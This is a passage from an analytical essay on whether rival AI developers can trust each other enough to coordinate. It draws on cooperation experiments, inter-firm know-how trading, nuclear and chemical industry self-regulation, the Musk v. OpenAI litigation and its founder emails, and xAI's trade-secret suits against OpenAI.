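In these games every defection was deliberate and visible, so the misreadings that Askell and colleagues warn about could not occur. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber made such misreadings possible in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a study in which 384 volunteers played a game at a Harvard laboratory. In most sessions, each choice had a one-in-eight chance of turning into its opposite. Players knew the error rate and learned when their own choice had been reversed, but not whether a partner's defection was an accident. After every round there was a seven-in-eight chance of another round.

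A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8 points, depending on the session. At the lowest benefit, cooperation could not last in theory, but players cooperated 32% of the time. At the higher benefits, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time.

They were also patient. In the sessions where lasting cooperation was possible, players cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and some then tried to restore cooperation. The successful strategies in these sessions all overlooked a first defection. Players who always defected did badly against partners willing to cooperate with anyone who cooperated back. A later replication succeeded, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an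 online catalogue of replications.

Cooperation survived occasional misunderstandings much better than frequent ones. With the highest benefit, players cooperated 78% of the time when there were no errors and 82% when one choice in sixteen went wrong, but only 59% when one in eight did.

This experiment suggests that hostility can do damage that the correlation between trust and cooperation doesn't capture. The players excused a first defection because they knew accidents were common. A company that already thinks its rival is dishonest is less likely to consider that a harmful act was an accident, and may retaliate against the first ambiguous one. Fudenberg and colleagues didn't test this, since their players had no history with each other, but the explanation fits their results.

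### Steel companies that trained their competitors' workers

Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, found that engineers at rival firms in the American steel industry regularly phoned each other for advice, which players in laboratory experiments can't do. He studied mini-mills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from iron ore. He chose eleven of the roughly 40 producers: the four largest, six others picked at random, and Quanex, which he added because people in the industry had told him that it behaved differently. He interviewed managers at all eleven, mostly by telephone.

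All the companies except Quanex said they routinely traded technical know-how they considered proprietary, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference who worked for another company. That engineer would help if the answer wasn't vital to his own company and the caller seemed likely to be useful later. Some companies trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

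The companies kept no record of the help they exchanged, but they expected help in return. A manager at Chaparral, one of the largest producers, said that it would not let competitors into its plants if they refused to let it into theirs. Companies with little to offer got little help. Quanex said that it had nothing to learn from the others, although some of them disagreed. It considered makers of specialty steel its real competitors and said that secrecy was normal among them.

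The engineers needed no contract or inspector to trade advice. The arrangement worked because each exchange was small, the recipient could quickly tell whether the advice was good, and an engineer who gave nothing back would soon stop getting answers. Personal ambition may also have helped. As von Hippel points out, an engineer who helps people at a competing company may improve his chances of a job there, as long as he doesn't betray his current employer. The movement of staff between AI companies could therefore help their researchers cooperate, even while it infuriates their employers.

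The mini-mills are weaker evidence about hostility. The companies competed, but nothing in the interviews shows that they disliked each other. The managers were also describing their own behavior, and although von Hippel cross-checked their claims about who had invented what, he could not check their claims about trading. He also found trading in aerospace, but rarely or never among makers of powdered-metal parts. The study therefore shows that commercial rivals can help each other regularly without being forced to, but not how common this is.

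### Friendship, inspection and penalties

In *Friendships among Competitors in the Sydney Hotel Industry*, Ingram and Roberts (2000) mapped friendships between the managers of competing hotels and compared them with each hotel's revenue per available room. Hotels whose managers had friends among their competitors earned considerably more, and they did better still when those friends were also friends with each other. This may be partly because managers of successful hotels find it easier to make friends. Managers were also more likely to be friends if their hotels competed directly, which goes against the assumption that competition produces enmity.

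Friends who ran competing hotels exchanged information and sent each other guests when they were full. They also competed less fiercely on price, which benefited the hotels at their guests' expense. Personal ties between competitors can support cooperation that the public would want to prevent, as Silicon Valley companies' agreements not to recruit each other's engineers also showed. An AI slowdown that relied on friendship between chief executives would raise the same suspicion, even if its purpose were safety.

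American nuclear companies relied much less on friendship. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The title of Rees's (1994) history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their problem. Another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so every company had a selfish reason to care about safety at the worst-run plant. INPO sent teams of experienced nuclear staff into the plants, rated what they found and showed chief executives how their plants compared with others.

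Peer pressure was sometimes not enough without the government regulator behind it. INPO criticized the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without getting the changes it wanted. The breakthrough came only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

The chemical industry had a similar reason to act together after December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 its American trade association introduced a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, and members had to accept its codes of conduct. But in its early years the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members that ignored the codes. *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members.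 It found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that members improved more slowly.

Both industries faced shared blame for one company's disaster, so shared blame was evidently not enough. The results most plausibly differed because nuclear operators could see inside each other's plants and feared a regulator, whereas a chemical company could benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work. Laboratory evidence on penalties is consistent with this. In a public-good game, players decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) explains that free riding falls sharply if players can punish each other.

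Two industries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. A nuclear accident is a single dramatic event, while most chemical emissions are routine and the public rarely notices them. The nuclear operators also competed less. Von Hippel notes that electric utilities served different regions and so were not rivals, and he gives this as a reason they shared know-how so freely. INPO is good evidence that inspection backed by a regulator can hold an industry to a common standard, but weaker evidence that it can do so when companies are taking each other's customers.

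AI developers resemble both industries in part. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably expose all of them to public anger and new laws, so they face a version of the nuclear operators' shared problem. But the founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced neither inspections nor penalties, which made the forum look more like Responsible Care. Embedded evaluators would move the industry closer to INPO, provided someone could act on what they found.

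### When the prize is too large to share

The stakes in all of this work were far smaller than those that AI developers believe they face. The Harvard volunteers earned $22 on average, including $10 for turning up. A steel company that kept one rolling technique to itself for several years made an extra $140 a ton on a particular shape, until its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting. The sales department was furious, but the company survived. A developer that believes the first company to build AGI will gain a permanent advantage has more to fear from a leak or a rival's broken promise.

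von Hippel has a simple model of how the size of the prize affects sharing. Suppose that two companies each have a piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece is worth R to a company when both have it, and R + ΔR when only one does, so ΔR is the value of exclusivity. If the companies trade, each ends up with two shared pieces, worth 2R. If neither shares, each keeps one exclusive piece, worth R + ΔR. Trading is better for both when R is greater than ΔR.

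A company does best if it receives the other's know-how and gives nothing in return, which is worth 2R + ΔR. That makes each exchange a Prisoner's Dilemma, so trading lasts only if the companies deal with each other repeatedly. But if ΔR is greater than R, even two honest companies do better by keeping their secrets. With R = 10 and ΔR = 4, trading gives each company 20 and secrecy gives each 14. If ΔR rises to 15, trading still gives each 20, but secrecy gives 25.

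Aerospace engineers described something very similar. They normally exchanged know-how freely with people at competing companies. When a large government contract was coming up, they stopped sharing anything that might affect who won, because a competitor no longer had time to work out the answer independently. After the award they started sharing it again, and their opinion of one another's honesty need not have changed.

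Developers might share some safety findings even very late in a race, because a warning about a dangerous flaw often helps the recipient and does the sender little harm. Von Hippel gives the example of chemical companies exchanging information about the hazards of dioxin. Methods that make a model both safer and more capable are harder to give away. Slowing down is harder still, because a company would have to give up time, which is what the aerospace companies guarded most closely before a contract.

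Dal Bó and Fréchette also note that cooperation typically collapses towards the end of a game when players know in advance which round is the last. Aerospace companies could expect another contract after the one they lost, but a developer that believes AGI is close may not expect another round.

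## Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and what the trial record showed

OpenAI's founders had years of shared history when they fell out, unlike volunteers in a laboratory. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company brought hundreds of pieces of evidence into open court, including emails in which the founders told each other what they wanted and feared. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him, which makes the evidence more useful than the verdict for judging trust between developers.

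### Two lawsuits and a refused injunction

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, claiming that OpenAI and its leaders had broken a "Founding Agreement". According to OpenAI's later counterclaims (2025), he pieced this agreement together from the company's certificate of incorporation, a 2015 email exchange with Altman and a blog post. He argued that it obliged OpenAI to publish its latest technology and not to license it to Microsoft. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Musk withdrew it without giving a reason on 11 June 2024, the day before the judge was due to hear arguments.

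Musk, a donor who said that OpenAI had misused his gifts, sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court. The first count in *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) was promissory fraud, which means making a promise with no intention of keeping it. In November, *First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) expanded the case to 26 claims, including civil racketeering and self-dealing. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director close to Musk, and xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, joined him as plaintiffs. The new defendants included Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power.

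The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain OpenAI until the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied the request on 4 March 2025. The reasoning in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) helps distinguish Musk's complaint as a donor from xAI's complaint as a competitor.

xAI's main complaint was that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund their competitors. It offered three newspaper articles as evidence, which the judge called hearsay and gave little weight. It admitted that it could not produce a declaration from a single investor to confirm its theory. It had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. Altman declared that OpenAI had only warned certain investors that they would lose access to its confidential information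 if they took more than a passive stake in a competitor. The plaintiffs also objected to people with ties to Microsoft attending OpenAI's board, but those people had left before the plaintiffs raised the matter. A request about self-dealing failed because neither Musk nor Zilis was still a member of OpenAI with the right to bring it.

Musk came much closer to winning an injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. He argued that his gifts, which Judge Gonzalez Rogers put at more than $44 million, had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use money for the charitable purpose the donor intended. She found his emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence of such a commitment. But she also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. She called his chance of winning a "toss-up", which was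 not enough for an injunction, and offered him an early trial.

She was uncertain partly because the founders had only the emails, with no contract or gift document setting out terms and conditions. They had reassured each other for years without writing down what would count as a breach. Developers who promise each other to slow down will have the same problem if their promise is equally vague, and they may not have a court to resolve the dispute.

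### The takeover bid and the counterclaims

On 10 February 2025, six days after the hearing on the injunction, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for the non-profit's assets. The bidders included xAI and several investors in Musk's other companies. The board unanimously rejected the offer. OpenAI told the court that the offer contradicted Musk's case, since he was trying to buy the assets while asking a judge to block their transfer to a for-profit company. Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed that the offer undermined Musk's claim that a transfer would cause irreparable harm.

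OpenAI filed two counterclaims against Musk and xAI on 9 April 2025, one alleging unfair competition under California law and the other alleging interference with OpenAI's relationships with investors, employees and customers. Both rested mainly on the claim that the bid was a sham. OpenAI pointed out that the offer came with no evidence of financing and that none of the buyers had examined the business. It also said that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel. The most damaging detail came from Musk's own side. Ron Baron, one of the investors, had said on television that he had committed only $5 million, and he suggested that the purpose was to use the legal process to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.

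But a donor trying to protect a charity could also have had a reason to bid. OpenAI was planning to exchange the non-profit's interest in the business for shares in a new company, which meant deciding what that interest was worth. OpenAI complained that Musk was artificially raising the price, which would be bad for the new company's investors but good for the charity. Musk's lawyers also said that he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, according to an Axios report that OpenAI cited in a filing.

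In August 2025 the judge allowed the counterclaims to proceed, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). She also dismissed three of Musk's claims with prejudice, including the two racketeering claims, so he can't file them again. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, with the non-profit receiving 26% of the new company and Microsoft 27%. Musk would now have to persuade a court to undo the change rather than block it.

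### The trial and the time limits

Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she considered the evidence unclear. Musk claimed that he had made his gifts on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a non-profit.

By the eve of the trial, only two claims against OpenAI and its leaders remained, according to Fortune (2026), along with the claim against Microsoft. The table gives a cutoff date for each claim. If the claim arose before that date, Musk sued too late.

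| Claim | What it alleged | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman broke the charitable terms of Musk's gifts | August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | They unfairly profited from what the charity had built | August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft helped them break the trust | November 2021 |

International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists these dates by count number without naming the claims, but the filing dates indicate which claim each date applies to. August 2021 is three years before the federal suit, August 2022 is two years before it, and November 2021 is three years before the amended complaint that made Microsoft a defendant. The abandoned state suit evidently did not help Musk, since counting from its filing in February 2024 would have given earlier cut-offs.

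In a filing on 7 April 2026, Musk said he wanted to unwind OpenAI's restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and restore OpenAI as a non-profit research organisation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). Metz and Rocha put the money at stake at $150 billion in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead*. Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm and not to him.

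Judge Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into a first phase on whether the defendants had done wrong and a second, if necessary, on remedies. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* explains that she also limited the jury to an advisory role, so she could reject its conclusions. Jury selection began on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The claim that Microsoft had helped to break a trust also failed because, as Local News Matters explains, it depended on the claim about the trust itself.

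The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only questions about time limits. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", and he was right that it left his accusation undecided. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt overstated the verdict by presenting it as a finding that Musk had invented his complaint after the fact.

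Still, the time limit is relevant to how seriously to take Musk's complaint. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in a public blog post in March 2019. According to OpenAI, Musk knew beforehand, turned down a stake, and asked Altman that day to make clear he had "no financial interest" in it. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. All of this happened more than two years before the earliest cut-off date, and a donor who considered any for-profit arm a betrayal could have objected then.

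Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In the summer, International Business Times Australia still described the appeal as a vow. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports a notice of appeal in July, but in a separate case. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thinks courts very rarely allow appeals on time limits because the rule is usually clear. The jury's verdict decided neither of OpenAI's counterclaims. Another law professor, Peter Molk, told Metz and Rocha that the evidence could give the state attorneys general who approved OpenAI's restructuring a reason to look at it again.

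### What the founders wrote to each other

The founders' emails from 2015 to 2018 are better evidence of what they thought than anything they have said since, because they wrote them years before they went to court. Testimony is weaker evidence because witnesses know what their side needs, but they give it under oath and the other side's lawyers can challenge them. Posts on social media have neither safeguard. The main danger with the documents is that lawyers choose them and explain them in the way that helps their client.

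The most quoted emails come from September 2017, when the founders were arguing about who would control a for-profit OpenAI. Musk told the others, "Guys, I've had enough." He said they should either start something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. OpenAI presents the email as Musk's anger at failing to get control, while Musk submitted it as evidence that his money depended on OpenAI remaining a non-profit. The email is compatible with both interpretations. But the account of the exchange in OpenAI's counterclaims omits the line that helps Musk most, Altman's reply, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

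The picture of why Musk sought control also depends on who selects the evidence. OpenAI alleges that he wanted most of the shares because he needed $80 billion for a colony on Mars, and that he had his wealth manager register a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies that September. Sutskever wrote to Musk that the negotiation had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you", and that the founders should not create a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose to.

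OpenAI quotes that passage in its counterclaims but leaves out what Sutskever wrote to Altman in the same email, which became public among the exhibits to Musk's complaint. Writing for himself and Brockman, Sutskever told Altman, "We haven't been able to fully trust your judgements throughout this process." He asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman and whether AGI was really his main motivation. So two of the four founders distrusted the other two because they suspected that both men, who spoke of building AGI for everyone, also wanted it for themselves.

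Brockman's private notes from late 2017, which Musk's lawyers used in the case, also raise doubts about his candour. In them, he worried that Musk could correctly say the others had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company. OpenAI replied that Musk's side had quoted the notes out of context and left out the demands Brockman was reacting to. The notes are good evidence that Brockman felt uneasy, but much weaker evidence that anyone had broken a legal duty. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that the trial had produced no smoking-gun document, and the judge said that the case depended on whom the jurors believed.

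Fear of DeepMind recurs throughout the correspondence and helped cause the quarrel. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a victory for it would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is almost exactly the enmity described in the race models. He later put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at "0%" without a dramatic change in its execution and resources. Distrust of DeepMind led the founders to consider a for-profit company to compete with it. They then had to ask which of them would control that company, and they came to distrust each other.

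The emails also show that the founders promised more openness in public than they agreed to in private. In December 2015 OpenAI said publicly that it would collaborate freely. A month later Sutskever proposed that it become less open as it got closer to building AI, saying it was "totally OK to not share science", and Musk agreed. The exchange weakens Musk's later argument that OpenAI owed him openness. It also suggests that outsiders should be careful about relying on a developer's founding announcement, even when the people who wrote it are on good terms.

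At the trial, Musk and Altman each accused the other of breaking his word. Musk told jurors the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had "abandoned us, not come through on his promises". Altman had a point, because in 2015 Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding and offered to cover whatever others did not provide, but he gave about $40 million. Musk said he stopped paying because of deceptive conduct, so each man could say the other's conduct had released him from his own promise.

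Relations between Altman and Musk were at times better than they looked in court. In February 2023 Altman asked Zilis, who was then still on OpenAI's board, whether he should praise Musk publicly, and he later did. Altman was trying to repair the relationship, but Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in March.

### Altman's removal and the talks with Anthropic

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, announcing that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. He returned five days later, after pressure from employees and investors. The board said little at the time about its reasons. Sutskever, who had been one of the directors, gave a fuller account on 1 October 2025, when Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath as part of the lawsuit.

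Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He sent it in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the problem go away.

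Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of her claims with the people they concerned. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, which would give him a reason to play down his accusations rather than exaggerate them. The testimony is therefore very good evidence that senior people at OpenAI distrusted Altman, but weaker evidence that each accusation was true.

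Other OpenAI insiders expressed similar doubts. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to be heard in support of Musk's case. Their filing included a statement that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about agreements that forbade them to criticise the company after leaving. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman and lost their board seats when he returned, testified about the decision at the trial. None of these people was neutral, but most were not running a competitor, as Musk was, so their doubts are harder to dismiss than his.

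Within a day of the dismissal, the board was discussing a merger with Anthropic under which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Reuters had reported in November 2023, citing anonymous sources, that the directors approached Dario Amodei about this and that he declined. Sutskever confirmed under oath that there had been talks, including a call with Anthropic's leadership. He said he was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive, and Toner seemed the most supportive. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

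This is the closest that two frontier developers are known to have come to the idea in OpenAI's Charter that one project might stop competing with another. The circumstances were quite different, though, because nobody claimed that Anthropic was about to build AGI. OpenAI's directors had no chief executive and were looking for someone they trusted to run the company. Some of them apparently trusted the leaders of a competitor, founded by people who had left OpenAI over safety, more than they had trusted their own chief executive. An observer who assumed a single level of trust between OpenAI and Anthropic would have missed this.

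The episode also shows why trust between a few directors is not enough. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and its investors wanted him back too. Even if Anthropic had accepted, the directors might have had little of the company left to hand over. An agreement to slow down would face the same difficulty, because the people who sign it must be able to get their companies to follow it.

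### A donor enforcing a promise or a competitor hampering a rival

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the jurors heard two accounts. Musk said OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a shared vision of a non-profit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit. Altman said Musk was trying to hobble OpenAI to help his own company.

Musk's conduct since 2023 fits Altman's account better. OpenAI alleges that he registered xAI in March 2023 and did not announce it until July. In between, it says, his lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI, describing Musk as a concerned former donor and not mentioning the new company. OpenAI also alleges that Musk later encouraged investors not to put money into Stargate, a data centre venture in which it was a partner. Neither side disputes the date of xAI's founding or its part in the lawsuit. A donor who wanted to keep OpenAI charitable had no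 obvious reason to make xAI a plaintiff or to ask the court for protection in raising money.

The complaint about the charity does not depend on Musk's motives. The judge found it serious enough for a trial but found very little evidence for the complaints that mainly concerned xAI. Former employees with no competing company to protect also thought OpenAI was abandoning its original purpose. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit, but that decision was not a ruling that OpenAI had kept its promises.

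Musk's decision to give any damages to OpenAI's charity doesn't settle whether he was a sincere donor or a hostile competitor. Giving up a claim to as much as $150 billion seems to favour the donor's account. But a competitor might have done the same, because removing Altman and Brockman and undoing the restructuring would have hurt OpenAI badly just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public, whoever received the damages.

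Musk most likely had both sincere and competitive motives for suing. He had warned in 2016 that no company or person should control AI, and he probably did feel cheated, but he also had a company that would gain if OpenAI lost. Someone deciding whether to trust him in a future agreement should give more weight to how he pursued his complaint than to whether he believed it.

One accusation in OpenAI's counterclaims matters more for coordination than the rest of the case. Days after registering xAI, Musk supported the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. OpenAI told the court that the pause would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else, above all Musk, caught up. Musk had worried about AI for years, so his support may have been sincere, but he had no model of his own to pause. OpenAI's response shows how a call for a slowdown can lower trust when the person making it would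 lose nothing. A rival who later calls for a pause in good faith may meet the same suspicion.

The trial could not settle whether any of these people were right about the danger. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* records that in February 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether the jury should hear about Altman's dismissal and AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Gonzalez Rogers replied that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. So the jurors heard a lot about who had promised what but little about why the founders had considered those promises so important. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have never fought a case like this against each other, so outsiders have no comparable collection of their private emails. OpenAI may look less trustworthy than they do partly because a court forced it to disclose private files.

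### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

During the lawsuit, in 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents or testimony) to non-profits that had no part in its founding but had criticised its restructuring. That October, NBC News counted at least seven such groups, including Encode, which campaigns for AI legislation; the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies; the San Francisco Foundation; and the Future of Life Institute.

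OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing the opposition to its plans. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction, and argued that it was normal to ask who was backing Encode. The suspicion had some basis, since Musk was campaigning against OpenAI and had been an early donor to the Future of Life Institute.

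But OpenAI asked for much more than the names of donors. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August 2025 with a demand that covered his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, a state bill on AI safety. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that OpenAI wanted information on everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. Both organisations denied receiving money from Musk and accused OpenAI of using his lawsuit to intimidate small groups that could not easily afford lawyers. Calvin said that Encode refused to hand over the documents and that OpenAI never replied.

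Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, publicly criticised the company over the subpoenas, which suggests that not everyone there agreed with them. Companies often use subpoenas broadly in large cases, and a lawyer defending OpenAI against a $150 billion claim had reason to look for Musk's influence everywhere. But OpenAI could have asked about funding much more narrowly, and an interest in funding makes it hard to explain why it demanded a critic's conversations with lawmakers.

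The damage from this could outlast the case. Groups like these help check whether developers keep their safety promises, and they rely on current and former employees talking to them. An employee who thinks a lawsuit might expose those conversations has good reason to stay silent. Rival developers would then have fewer independent people to tell them whether OpenAI was keeping its side of an agreement.

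## Trade-secret and antitrust suits between AI companies

xAI joined Musk's case about OpenAI's charitable purpose with complaints of its own as a competitor, and made little headway with them. It has also sued separately. In one case it alleges that OpenAI obtained its secrets by hiring its engineers, and in another that OpenAI and Apple conspired against competitors. These cases concern how the companies compete, and not what OpenAI's founders promised a donor. They also put at risk the engineers who would do most of the informal talking between developers.

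### What a trade-secret plaintiff must prove

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue in federal court over a stolen trade secret. It first has to show that it has one: information that it took reasonable steps to keep secret, and that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out. It then has to show that the defendant misappropriated the secret. Judge Rita Lin, who handled both of xAI's trade-secret cases, listed three ways of doing so in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026):

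- acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means;
- disclosing it without the owner's consent;
- using it without the owner's consent.

An engineer who copies source code to a personal account before resigning may well have broken this law. Hiring the engineer does not by itself make the new employer liable. The old employer needs evidence that the new one acquired, disclosed or used the secret itself, or encouraged the engineer to take it.

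The alternative is vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for what its staff do in their jobs. It requires that the engineer used the secret after starting the new job, within the scope of that job and at least partly for the new employer's benefit. The employer can then be liable even if it had forbidden the use. A theft before the first day of work isn't enough by itself. Lin reasoned that otherwise a company would risk a lawsuit every time it unknowingly hired someone who had taken files when leaving their last job.

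Courts in some states let a plaintiff argue that a former employee will inevitably use the old employer's secrets in a similar job. The trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, explains that California's courts reject this argument because it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a ban on working for competitors, which state policy doesn't allow. Most of the hiring in these suits took place in California, so the plaintiffs had to show what the hiring company did, however suspicious the departures looked.

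A company that hires a competitor's employees can still lose a trade-secret suit. National Law Review describes a case outside AI in which three senior engineers left Comet Technologies for a competitor, XP Power, allegedly with thousands of confidential files. Comet argued that they used the files to give XP designs and a development plan for competing products. A jury found that XP had misappropriated three trade secrets and awarded Comet $40 million, half of it as punishment. The trial court added more than $17 million for Comet's legal fees.

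In 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the judgment and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors that XP had to prove the information was easy to find out by proper means, when Comet should have had to prove it was not. An AI company suing over a training method could find this hard to prove, since researchers at several developers may well reach the same method independently.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

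xAI began with a person. Xuechen Li was a senior engineer who had worked on training Grok, xAI's chatbot, and had an offer from OpenAI. On 28 August 2025 Musk's company sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating a California law on computer access, and fraud. It alleged that he had copied its entire code base. OpenAI was not a defendant.

At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer conceded that Lin would issue a temporary restraining order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The lawyer worried that some of the order's terms might force Li to incriminate himself, because he also faced a possible criminal case. Lin signed a modified version of xAI's draft the same day. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary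 Restraining Order* (2025) also allowed xAI to start gathering evidence early.

The order barred Li from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession. OpenAI then withdrew the job offer. Within days of suing, xAI had prevented the outcome it said it feared most. As Tishler points out, this later hurt its case against OpenAI, because Li never worked there and xAI could not argue that he had used its code on OpenAI's behalf.

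Asked under oath whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI, Li later refused to answer, invoking his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. Civil courts may sometimes count such a refusal against a person, but it is weak evidence here because lawyers would probably advise anyone under criminal investigation to stay silent.

### The first complaint against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI itself on 24 September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" meant to get at its secrets, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reported. Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, were the main targets, and xAI said that OpenAI had enticed them with large pay packages to steal its code. OpenAI (2025) answered on 2 October that the theories had no merit and that the case was a new chapter in a series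 of suits by Musk.

The table gives xAI's allegations about each of the eight, together with Lin's reasons for thinking that they did not implicate OpenAI.

| Former xAI employee | What xAI alleged | Why it did not implicate OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Copied source code during his recruitment and revealed secrets in an interview | He never worked at OpenAI, and nothing showed that OpenAI encouraged the copying or recognised any secrets |
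| Jimmy Fraiture | Copied source code and a recording of Musk to his own device a day after accepting OpenAI's offer | Nothing showed that he used either at OpenAI |
| A finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked for a certification as he left | People have many reasons to be hostile when they leave a job |
| Pham and Knight | Kept work chats and shared information from them with an unnamed third party | The information may not have included trade secrets, and sharing it was not evidently part of their new jobs |
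| Ruddarraju | Tried to open an internal document about data centres after joining OpenAI | He failed |
| Pothanis and Dalton | Left xAI for OpenAI | xAI described no specific act by either |

xAI's best evidence against OpenAI itself concerned a recruiter. Li and Fraiture had both communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, around the time they allegedly copied files. At about the time of one of Li's downloads, the recruiter replied "nw!" to a message whose contents xAI didn't know. Lin accepted that this was a positive reaction, but a positive reaction to an unknown message doesn't show that OpenAI encouraged a theft. A recruiter also has an innocent reason to use a private channel when approaching a competitor's staff.

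Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). She thought xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", but xAI had sued only OpenAI.

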